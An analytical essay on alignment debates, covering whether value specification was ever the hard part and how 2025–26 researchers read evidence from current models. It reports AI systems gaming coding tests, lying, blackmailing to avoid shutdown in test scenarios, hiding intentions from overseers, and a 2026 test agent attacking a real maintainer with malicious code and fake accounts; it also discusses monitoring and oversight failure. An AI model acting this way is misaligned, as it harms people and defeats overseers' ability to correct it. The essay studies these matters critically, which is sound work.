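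In early 2019, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov published *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*, a post about household robots. A robot that maximizes a reward for cleaning is indifferent to anything the reward leaves out, such as a vase in its way. They proposed inferring the missing preferences from the state of the room, since an intact vase suggests that people have been walking around it. They distinguished this problem from robots failing in unfamiliar conditions, since it would remain even for a robot that worked reliably.

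Similar worries were common among academics. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh points out that when people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they say "collision avoidance". A car that pursues only that goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick.

### Barnett's case that this part proved easier

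Barnett argues that MIRI presented two problems as hard, and that one of them now looks easier. The easier one is getting a function developers can use to judge how good an outcome is. The other is making an AI care about those judgments. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to moral questions and does what people intend, so developers could ask its successors whether an outcome is good and use the answers as such a function. Barnett distinguishes this from having an AI that merely understands human values, which might lie or stay silent. He does not accuse MIRI of having said that AI would never understand them.

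His strongest quotation comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment problems. The page says that a function from a physical description of the universe to "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory" would probably solve the whole problem of value identification. It adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for learning such a function had quickly failed.

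The passage shows that its author considered the function important and did not have one, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 comes close to being one. GPT-4 judges written descriptions about as well as an ordinary person, whereas the Arbital function would work on the physical state of the universe and get everything right. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand judgment much better than a human's, and that the 2007 parable was about judgments an ordinary person would make. Yudkowsky has also written that by "alignment" he means only getting an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not matching human values exactly.

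About a year later, in a review of the post, Barnett kept his view but regretted his careless wording, and he restated the point in terms of behavior. Around 2015, he wrote, people on LessWrong commonly expected that developers would give a general AI a specific goal and that the AI would pursue a subtly flawed version of it to the extreme. Language models instead generally act on what users mean. The restated point is harder to dismiss as being only about knowledge, but it describes how current models behave, not how a much more capable system would.

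### The reply that the hard part is caring

Texts from 2015, too early to have been influenced by GPT-4, support MIRI's defenders. Soares separated understanding from caring that year, and outsiders noticed the distinction. In a 2015 discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader explained Yudkowsky's view of an AI that puts people on a dopamine drip to make them happy. The reader said the AI would understand perfectly well that its programmers didn't want this, but "it just won't care".

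They also doubt that a function of the kind Barnett describes would help much. Bensinger pointed out that developers could already get good judgments about human values from a human, and asked what problem getting them from an AI would solve. Barnett thinks having the function in a computer is considerably more useful. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can attach a function directly to an AI's goals. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and a capable AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well.

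Success with weak systems may also be misleading. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an AI that programmers build to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it suggests heroin, and the programmers forbid that. Later it wants to alter people's brains, realises that its programmers would object, and keeps its behavior reassuring, so they believe it has made moral progress. This AI speaks English and understands its programmers. On this view, good answers to moral questions, like smiles, are a measure that works only until a powerful system pursues it. If so, both optimists and pessimists would have expected GPT-4's good behavior.

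The reply shows that MIRI thought caring was hard, but not that it thought specification was easy. Bensinger's own account supports the claim that specification was never *the* hard part, but not the stronger claim that it was never *a* hard part. He recalls that MIRI adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem, and admits that its usage was needlessly confusing. The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein fits his memory, with about two pages on value specification and about five on the design of reliable agents.

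Bensinger made a more important concession about timing. According to Barnett, he said he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models. Barnett suspects that specification looked harder to them because they expected this language ability to arrive just before dangerous AI, too late to help with alignment.

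How much anyone should learn from GPT-4 depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a pessimist in 2019 would have given a 30% chance that AI could judge everyday outcomes well years before it became dangerous, and an optimist would have given 90%. The likelihood ratio is 3, so someone undecided between the two views should move from 50% to 75% in the optimist's favor. If both would have said 90%, the ratio is 1 and nobody should move. People who say "we never thought that was hard" are in effect claiming that both sides would have given the same high number, but Bensinger's concession about timing suggests that MIRI was closer to the pessimist in the first case.

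### The household robot

In another LessWrong discussion, Barnett extended the complaint to alignment researchers generally. He asked readers to imagine that someone builds a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its owner shut it down. He thought this would solve a substantial part of the problem as Shah and Krasheninnikov had described it. But he predicted that many people on the forum would respond, "We never thought that was the hard bit of the problem." He asked why, if they had really thought so, almost nobody had said it at the time.

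As an example, a commenter cited a method Alex Turner posted in June 2018 for keeping robots from breaking vases. Another researcher, Abram Demski, had replied that it might help align housecleaning robots but was not obviously helpful for superintelligence. Demski also worried that a large literature of this kind could make things worse. The commenter also cited a 2019 list of about 30 sources of AI risk, only one of which was the inability to specify real-world goals.

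Barnett found neither source convincing. Demski had asked for methods that also work for more capable systems, which is different from calling the robot problem easy. The other source was an unranked list, with this item third. Barnett is right that neither source includes an estimate of how hard the robot problem would be. But Demski wrote beforehand that solving it might not count for much, so at least one researcher did not invent that position afterwards.

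### Two researchers who checked their own records

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI, answered Barnett by reviewing his own writing from 2014 to 2020. He said he had repeatedly predicted that AI would be good at judging which behavior people would approve of long before it was catastrophically dangerous. His main worries were systems whose proposals are too clever for humans to evaluate, and systems that behave well until they can safely stop. If his summary is accurate, he can fairly say that getting AI to judge what people would approve of was never the hard part.

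Readers can check most, but not all, of that against Christiano's posts. He said that by 2017 he expected human feedback to work well for language models, and that this expectation influenced his research priorities and discussions inside OpenAI but was not clear in his public writing. He also warned that his reading of his own history was probably very biased, and asked readers to send him quotations that contradicted it.

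He admitted one large mistake. In 2018 and 2019 he had expected developers to spend most of their computing power on reinforcement learning over long tasks, in which a system learns from the eventual results of many steps. He feared that this would make alignment harder. Language models instead relied mostly on imitating text, and he now thought alignment somewhat easier. But he also looked up forecasts he had shared in the fall of 2018. He had given a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would lead to transformative AI by 2028, and another 7.5% chance that it would produce capable enough models by then, with the transformation following over five to ten years. So he had taken short-task training more seriously than his account of the mistake suggests.

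About a year later, a reader asked whether Christiano had been less wrong than he thought. By then, companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to work through long problems. Christiano had said in the original comment that such training might become more important. His prediction looks better or worse depending on when someone checks it, like the MATH forecast that would have looked too optimistic a day earlier.

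Rohin Shah, whose post Barnett had used as his example, gave a less flattering account of himself. When he entered the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to construct a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for an AI to maximize, and that small errors in it would be disastrous. He now calls that framing clearly wrong. He moved away from it during 2018, but probably still considered such errors a significant problem until around mid-2019. His account is consistent with what he wrote at the time. The introduction to *Value Learning*, the series of posts he began in late 2018, says it is difficult to give an AI the correct utility function and promises to revisit the arguments for using one at all.

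Shah also warned against treating conference papers, or posts for other machine learning researchers, as statements of belief. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically sound but rejected it because its motivation was the safety of human-level AI, which the reviewer did not believe in. Researchers who expect such reviews have a reason to use everyday examples, such as vases, instead. The warning is sensible, but going by the dates Shah gives, he was probably still worried about specification when the robot post appeared. He says he kept working on such projects partly because he likes to finish things and had a thesis to write, so a researcher's choice of topic is also an imperfect guide to what they think is hard.

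### Hindsight bias or vague texts

Hindsight bias would explain people who now remember expecting language models to follow everyday instructions but wrote nothing of the kind at the time. It fits the strong version of the reply, that everyone serious always knew this part would be easy. Shah's account and MIRI's lists of major obstacles contradict that version. One reviewer of Barnett's post remarked that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008. The same reviewer had trouble recalling any major change of mind from his twenties and thirties, and suspected that this made him defensive too.

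Critics can be biased as well. Like Fischhoff's students who knew how the Gurkha war had ended, someone who has used GPT-4 may read the earlier writing selectively, noticing the sentences about machines that misunderstand people and skipping those about machines that understand and don't care. Barnett's use of Soares's remark about extracting preferences may be an example.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by the ambiguity of the word "specify", without assuming bias. It can mean writing a formula by hand, getting reliable judgments out of a trained system, or putting the right goal into an AI. MIRI's writers moved between these meanings, and before language models they had little reason to separate them. Two honest readers can therefore interpret the same page in opposite ways. The record is less ambiguous about when AI would understand language, and both Bensinger's admission and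 the written evidence suggest that people were too pessimistic about that.

Later statements can't show what anyone believed in 2019. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals, because training doesn't produce the goals they train for. This is consistent with the reply about caring, but they wrote it when everyone knew that language models could interpret instructions.

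Claims that something was obvious are weak evidence of how hard it was. In a LessWrong argument about old forecasts of AI progress, one commenter said people should give credit for a correct prediction but ignore the forecaster's claim that it was obvious. Another replied that the claim does count if the forecaster also made it in advance.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Private records from before 2020, such as emails, grant proposals or hiring plans, would help most because they could show how much work MIRI expected value specification to take. If they describe a small task, the reply is accurate and the public texts were misleading, but if they describe years of work, the people who now call it easy have misremembered.

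The direction of the errors also helps tell hindsight bias from misunderstandings of vague texts, because hindsight bias should pull memories towards what happened, while misunderstandings should produce errors in both directions. A fair test would cover several predictions, including some that failed, and compare each person's memory with what they wrote. Christiano's and Shah's accounts are a start, but two volunteers willing to admit mistakes are unlikely to be typical.

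Informed readers have all heard of language models by now, so the nearest substitute for a fresh reading of the old essays is what readers wrote at the time. The 2015 comment supports MIRI, but a fair sample would include every comment under the disputed essays. Someone who didn't know which side each comment helped could sort them by whether the writer expected AI to misunderstand people or to understand them and not care.

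Researchers could prepare for the next dispute by writing down their expectations now. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. A bet on whether AI will care about those outcomes would be more useful, since both sides agree that question is still open. They would first have to agree on what would count as evidence that AI cares, and it would have to be something they could observe before AI is too powerful to correct.

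## What solved alignment problems show about the unsolved ones

Between November 2025 and January 2026, three researchers published assessments of alignment based on nearly the same facts. All three thought the newest language models behaved fairly well. Jan Leike concluded that alignment looks increasingly solvable, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso concluded that existing methods will probably be enough, but Evan Hubinger concluded that the hard part is still to come.

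Each of them could be learning too little or too much from solved problems. They learn too little if they forget how worried they used to be, and too much if they assume the open problems are as easy as the solved ones look in hindsight.

### Simple fixes for the models of 2025

In early 2025 AI companies were rapidly expanding their use of reinforcement learning. Leike, who led the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, worried that this training might produce models that pursue goals of their own and deceive people about them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by gaming the tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models trained this way would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but he reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it "didn't age well".

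His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, such as one where the model can prevent a shutdown only by harming people. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model was much better aligned than its May models, and its November model was better still.

The team used simple fixes to stop blackmail and similar behavior: some example answers, practice tasks and artificial data for the reward model. The behavior fell to essentially zero starting with September's model.

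Models might also score well because they can tell they are being tested and behave better as a result. Leike's team found a dataset that was making the November model more aware of being tested, and removed it. The finished model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, which is evidence that its good scores didn't come only from recognizing tests. But the developers used the audits to choose their fixes, so the scores may have improved more than behavior that the audits don't cover.

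Leike recorded his worry in a memo and now says it was wrong, so he is less likely to forget that he was surprised. Outsiders can't tell how wrong he was, because the memo is private and he gives no probabilities from it. There is more reason to doubt his description of the fixes as "simple", because he is describing them after the team found them and doesn't report how many other ideas failed.

But he doesn't treat these successes as typical of the problems that remain. He writes that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once people can no longer do that, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

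Leike is still optimistic because he thinks developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they only need an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that people will still be able to follow its work. If he is right, success on easy mode carries over to this AI, which is the system that matters most.

A reader of the post raised a good objection. Independent research groups make different mistakes and correct one another, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Every part of a project also involves small judgments, such as which results to plot. People might understand any single step of the AI's work and still be unable to check enough steps.

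### Difficulties that had not yet appeared

Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, is also positive about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he places alignment on his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial problems through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. He argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

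In early 2024 Hubinger presented three ways training could produce a misaligned model and gave a probability that each would be catastrophic.

| Route to misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a model with its own goals | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning accidentally favors a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
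| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and has barely been tested |

The middle row refers to the many characters that a model can imitate after training on human writing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever character scores best, which is sometimes a dishonest one.

The last route begins with training models on tasks such as running a business for years. Companies have a financial reason to do this, and those tasks reward gathering money and influence. Enough of this training could create an agent with lasting goals, which would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. Training on results could then no longer correct the agent, because its results would already be good.

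If we take the middle of each range, Hubinger's estimate for the first route fell from 7.5% to 3%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.6. That is a fair-sized update, but it barely changes the total risk because this route already worried him least. If the three routes are independent and the other two estimates stay the same, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe falls from 32–43% to 29–39%.

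The route he now calls untested already had the highest number in 2024. This is evidence against a suspicion critics might have, that he decided only afterwards that the solved part was never the hard part. Critics suspected MIRI of the same thing in the dispute over value specification. However, the 2024 figures come from his own later account of the presentation, so dated slides would be better evidence.

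Hubinger's point about easily detected characters is weaker than it looks. Researchers know only about the misaligned characters they have detected, so the known ones would mostly be easy to detect whether or not there were others that are hard to detect. (Hubinger doesn't think current models are secretly very misaligned.) His point does show that the fixes that worked were for visible failures.

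The claim that "we haven't reached the hard part yet" can also protect a theory from any evidence. Hubinger partly avoids this by naming a test for his theory, which is a lot of training on tasks that require pursuing goals over the long term in the real world. If companies do that and the models stay well behaved, his largest estimate should fall. He doesn't say how much training would be enough or how far the estimate should fall.

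### Failed predictions and failures that people can correct

Garriga-Alonso is the most optimistic of the three. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argues that existing tools will probably be enough. He left his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026).

He also argues, in a long reply to Hubinger, that the older, pessimistic theory predicted that AI would race past human intelligence within minutes, and that even human-level AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. Neither has happened, so people should trust the theory less.

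Failed predictions should count as evidence, but only to the extent that pessimists and optimists would have given them different odds beforehand. If the pessimists expected ruthlessness only after a lot of training on long tasks, both sides might have expected current models to be mild, in which case that mildness wouldn't be evidence for either side.

Garriga-Alonso cites no dated forecasts for these failures, and he combines claims that different people held with different confidence into one theory. Hubinger and his coauthors, for example, argued in early 2023 that training on text alone was likely to be safe.

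Garriga-Alonso also thinks some famous examples of misbehavior are misunderstandings. In one experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip about a merger while its colleagues pressed it to make money, and it bought the shares. He thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted this. The rate of such trades fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged them and rose to nearly 100% when the instructions encouraged them. This supports his reading, but it also means the model would break the law unless somebody told it not to.

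He also argues that nobody has seen a model plan to take over the world, even in its written reasoning, and that current models aren't clever enough to hide such plans. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely researchers would be to see a plan if there were one. If they would see it 90% of the time, finding nothing is ten times as probable when there are no plans as when there are. If they would see it only 30% of the time, finding nothing is about 1.4 times as probable.

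His most important argument is that alignment has turned out to be less hard than people feared because they "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks people can learn from these failures, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down, because no single new model will be so far ahead that one failure is final. He also expects each model to help people supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter.

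Hubinger replied that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself. It could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, and nobody can learn from a failure they haven't noticed. He also thinks the gap between one model and the next is growing. Another commenter objected that whether the gap is growing depends on the units used to measure it. In chess, computers became exponentially faster for decades while their ratings rose in roughly a straight line.

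Researchers could measure what matters for supervision by planting mistakes in each new model's work and checking whether the previous model catches as many as its own predecessor caught in the previous model's work.

Of the three, Garriga-Alonso is the most likely to be inferring too much from what has been solved. He compares his plan to mathematical induction, and his starting case is Claude 3 Opus, which he considers very well aligned. But one good model is no evidence that its values survive each handover to the next model. His evidence doesn't distinguish between a 95% and a 99% chance of preserving the values at each handover. If the handovers are independent, the chance of preserving the values through ten of them is about 60% in the first case and about 90% in the second.

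### Researchers solve the easy parts first

Someone who judges correctly how hard the solved alignment problems were could still misjudge the unsolved ones, partly because of the order in which problems get solved.

Suppose alignment consists of ten subproblems that need 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 researcher-years, and researchers solve them in that order. Once they have solved six of the ten, they have done 63 of the 1,023 researcher-years of work, or about 6%. A team of ten people would reach that point in a little over six years. The last four subproblems would take them another 96 years, though someone who judged progress by the number of subproblems solved would expect them to finish in about four.

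Growth in a field can hide the increasing effort each subproblem takes. If the first subproblem takes one researcher-year and each later one takes twice as many as the last, a field that starts with one researcher and doubles in size every year will solve one subproblem a year. Progress will look steady, but it will stay steady only as long as the workforce keeps doubling. Someone who recorded the researcher-years spent on each solved problem would notice the increase after three or four problems.

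The example assumes that solving one subproblem doesn't help with the next. If each solution reduced the work left on each remaining subproblem by a quarter, solving six out of ten would be 18% of the total work. If each solution halved it, every subproblem would take one researcher-year, and solving six out of ten would be 60% of the work. People who disagree about how far alignment has come may therefore be disagreeing about how much the existing solutions will help with the rest.

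A forum post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), tries to estimate the real figures, using the scale that Hubinger discusses:

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo, including the rocketry that led to it | 3.3–3.7 million |
| Alignment and AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The post's author guesses that 10–20% of the work on alignment is done. If that work has taken 10,000 person-years, the middle estimate, the whole problem would take 50,000 to 100,000, which is more than steam engine safety took but far less than Apollo did.

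These numbers are rough, because language models produced most of them and their estimates of the work on alignment varied several-fold. The 10–20% figure is a bigger weakness, because nobody can calculate what share of a job they have done without knowing the size of the whole job. By 1954, according to the same post, rocketry had taken about 27,000 person-years, and an American test missile could fly 200 miles. Those person-years were less than 1% of the work it would take to put people on the Moon, but an engineer in 1954 could not have known that.

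### Success where people can check the work

The other problem is that today's methods depend on people noticing what a model does wrong. Hubinger says that someone who can read a transcript and judge it has ground truth to check fixes against, and can keep trying them until the fault is gone. But once systems are smarter than their supervisors, the faults may be too subtle for the supervisors to see.

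Suppose a model has 100 faults, reviewers notice 90 of them, and developers fix 95% of the faults they know about. About 14 or 15 faults remain. Suppose a later model also has 100 faults, but its work is so complex that reviewers notice only 20. The developers again fix 95% of the known faults, and 81 remain. Their success rate on known faults is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a record of successful fixes that reviewers missed far more faults in the later model.

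Researchers are developing methods, called *scalable oversight*, for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which non-experts working with an AI assistant answered questions better than the non-experts or the assistant did alone. He takes this as evidence that weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems.

Commenters under Hubinger's post doubted that it shows this, because people and the AI of the time were good at different things. One commenter had worked on a follow-up and read some of the transcripts. In one transcript, the model had access to a story that the person hadn't read, and suggested an answer to a question about it. The person asked for the supporting passage and saw that the passage supported a different answer. People could correct the model because they read more carefully than models did in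 2022. A supervisor who is worse than the model at everything couldn't correct it this way.

Some people have nevertheless changed their minds a great deal because of how current models behave. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He is optimistic about using AI to supervise AI, partly because current models are more aligned than he had expected.

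Using the midpoint of each range, this reduces the odds by a factor of about 12, while Hubinger's single revision reduces them by a factor of 2.6. A change that large makes sense if current models are representative of later ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. But he thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

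Changed conditions can mislead pessimists too. Testers often remove a model's safeguards or design a scenario to provoke bad behavior, and the model's behavior in these tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Near misses that feel like successes

When a dangerous situation ends well, people tend to count it as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had participants rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a *near miss*, in which only chance prevented failure. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. This is a form of outcome bias, and it can keep people from asking the manager what nearly went wrong.

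In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group felt safer and made riskier choices, although its members hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Expertise may not help much, since in a related hurricane study described by Newswise, both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss.

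Some relaxation is reasonable, because escaping harm is evidence that the danger is smaller than feared, but the evidence is usually weak. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of storm has a 10% or a 30% chance of destroying their house. After one such storm spares the house, the probability they give to the 10% figure should rise from 50% to only 56%.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risks when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon adds in *Close encounters* that people can interpret almost any near miss either way, so the facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make them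 prepare.

An AI failure that does no harm is a near miss if developers were lucky, but if they caught it with a check that reliably catches such failures, it is evidence that the check works. Many of the failures of 2025 were easy to catch because the models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. That was more than luck, but no one could count on later models to do the same.

### Evidence from 2026

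An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows why it matters what prevented the harm. The institute was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to its first statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

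In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But the refusal was a stranger's decision, not one of the test's safeguards, so this was closer to a near miss than a success. The institute apparently agreed, since it searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior and began adding real-time monitoring to its tests.

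iTnews also reports the institute's statement that its test conditions differed from commercial use of the model. The incident is therefore limited evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves for its customers.

Leike could point out that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be a reaction to the test. Hubinger could say that this was another visible failure, of the kind people know how to correct.

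Anthropic separately reported four other incidents, also during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about how the model treats people it believes to be real. A search of the company's transcripts found nothing else as severe. But Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and a model may overlook what a similar model gets wrong, as Leike's commenter worried.

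The optimistic case also depends on whether people can keep watching what models do. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how well oversight will work as AI improves. The institute says safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Hubinger already saw signs in 2025 that models were getting better at recognising tests. Garriga-Alonso's argument that nobody has seen a model plot a takeover is reasonable as long as models can hardly hide anything, but it becomes weaker as they get better at hiding.

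Other developments support the optimists. By the time of Leike's post, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading. He thinks AI can take over more of the research in areas where people can measure progress. AI agents could also supply the growing workforce that later subproblems need. But AI's contribution so far is little evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet.

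Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer. He thinks problems are especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will have many more possible actions, including ways to deceive people about what they are doing. This is an opinion, but it carries some weight because Amodei also accepts encouraging evidence, including that models pick up many humanlike motivations from their training text.

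The progress Leike describes makes it more likely that developers can fix the failures they can see and measure, but it doesn't show whether failures will remain visible.

### Predictions to write down now

In his exchange with Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso listed the assumptions that matter most to his view and said it would be bad news for him if any of them were false. More people should do this. One assumption is that each new model will take less and less effort to align in cases people can check. Others are that the models' values won't drift, that progress won't keep accelerating, and that a model which seems aligned won't produce false safety research without leaving visible signs.

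The list has no dates or probabilities, so its author and his critics could still disagree about whether he was right. Anyone can make such a list more precise:

1. Choose one remaining problem and describe it narrowly. "Can people find flaws in research by a model that knows more than they do?" is better than "Is alignment hard?"
2. List some results that could appear by a set date, and decide who will judge them. Choose tests that are as close as possible to the conditions that matter.
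3. For each result, write down how probable it is if the problem is easy for current methods, and how probable if it is hard.
4. Keep a record of the work that goes into the problem, failed attempts included.
5. On the date, update with the numbers on the page, however obvious the result looks by then.

The table shows how this could look for someone who starts undecided. The probabilities are only examples.

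| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance if the problem is easy | Chance if it is hard | Belief that it is easy, if this happens | Belief that it is easy, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People helped by a weaker model find 90% of the flaws planted in a stronger model's research | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| A model trained on long business tasks behaves equally well when it believes nobody is watching | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
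| The next models score better on automated audits | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The last row describes the kind of news companies report most often. Someone who gave these numbers expects audit scores to improve whether the problem is easy or hard, so good scores should barely change their view, though bad ones should worry them. If they hadn't written the numbers down, they could easily count each new improvement as another sign that the problem is easy.
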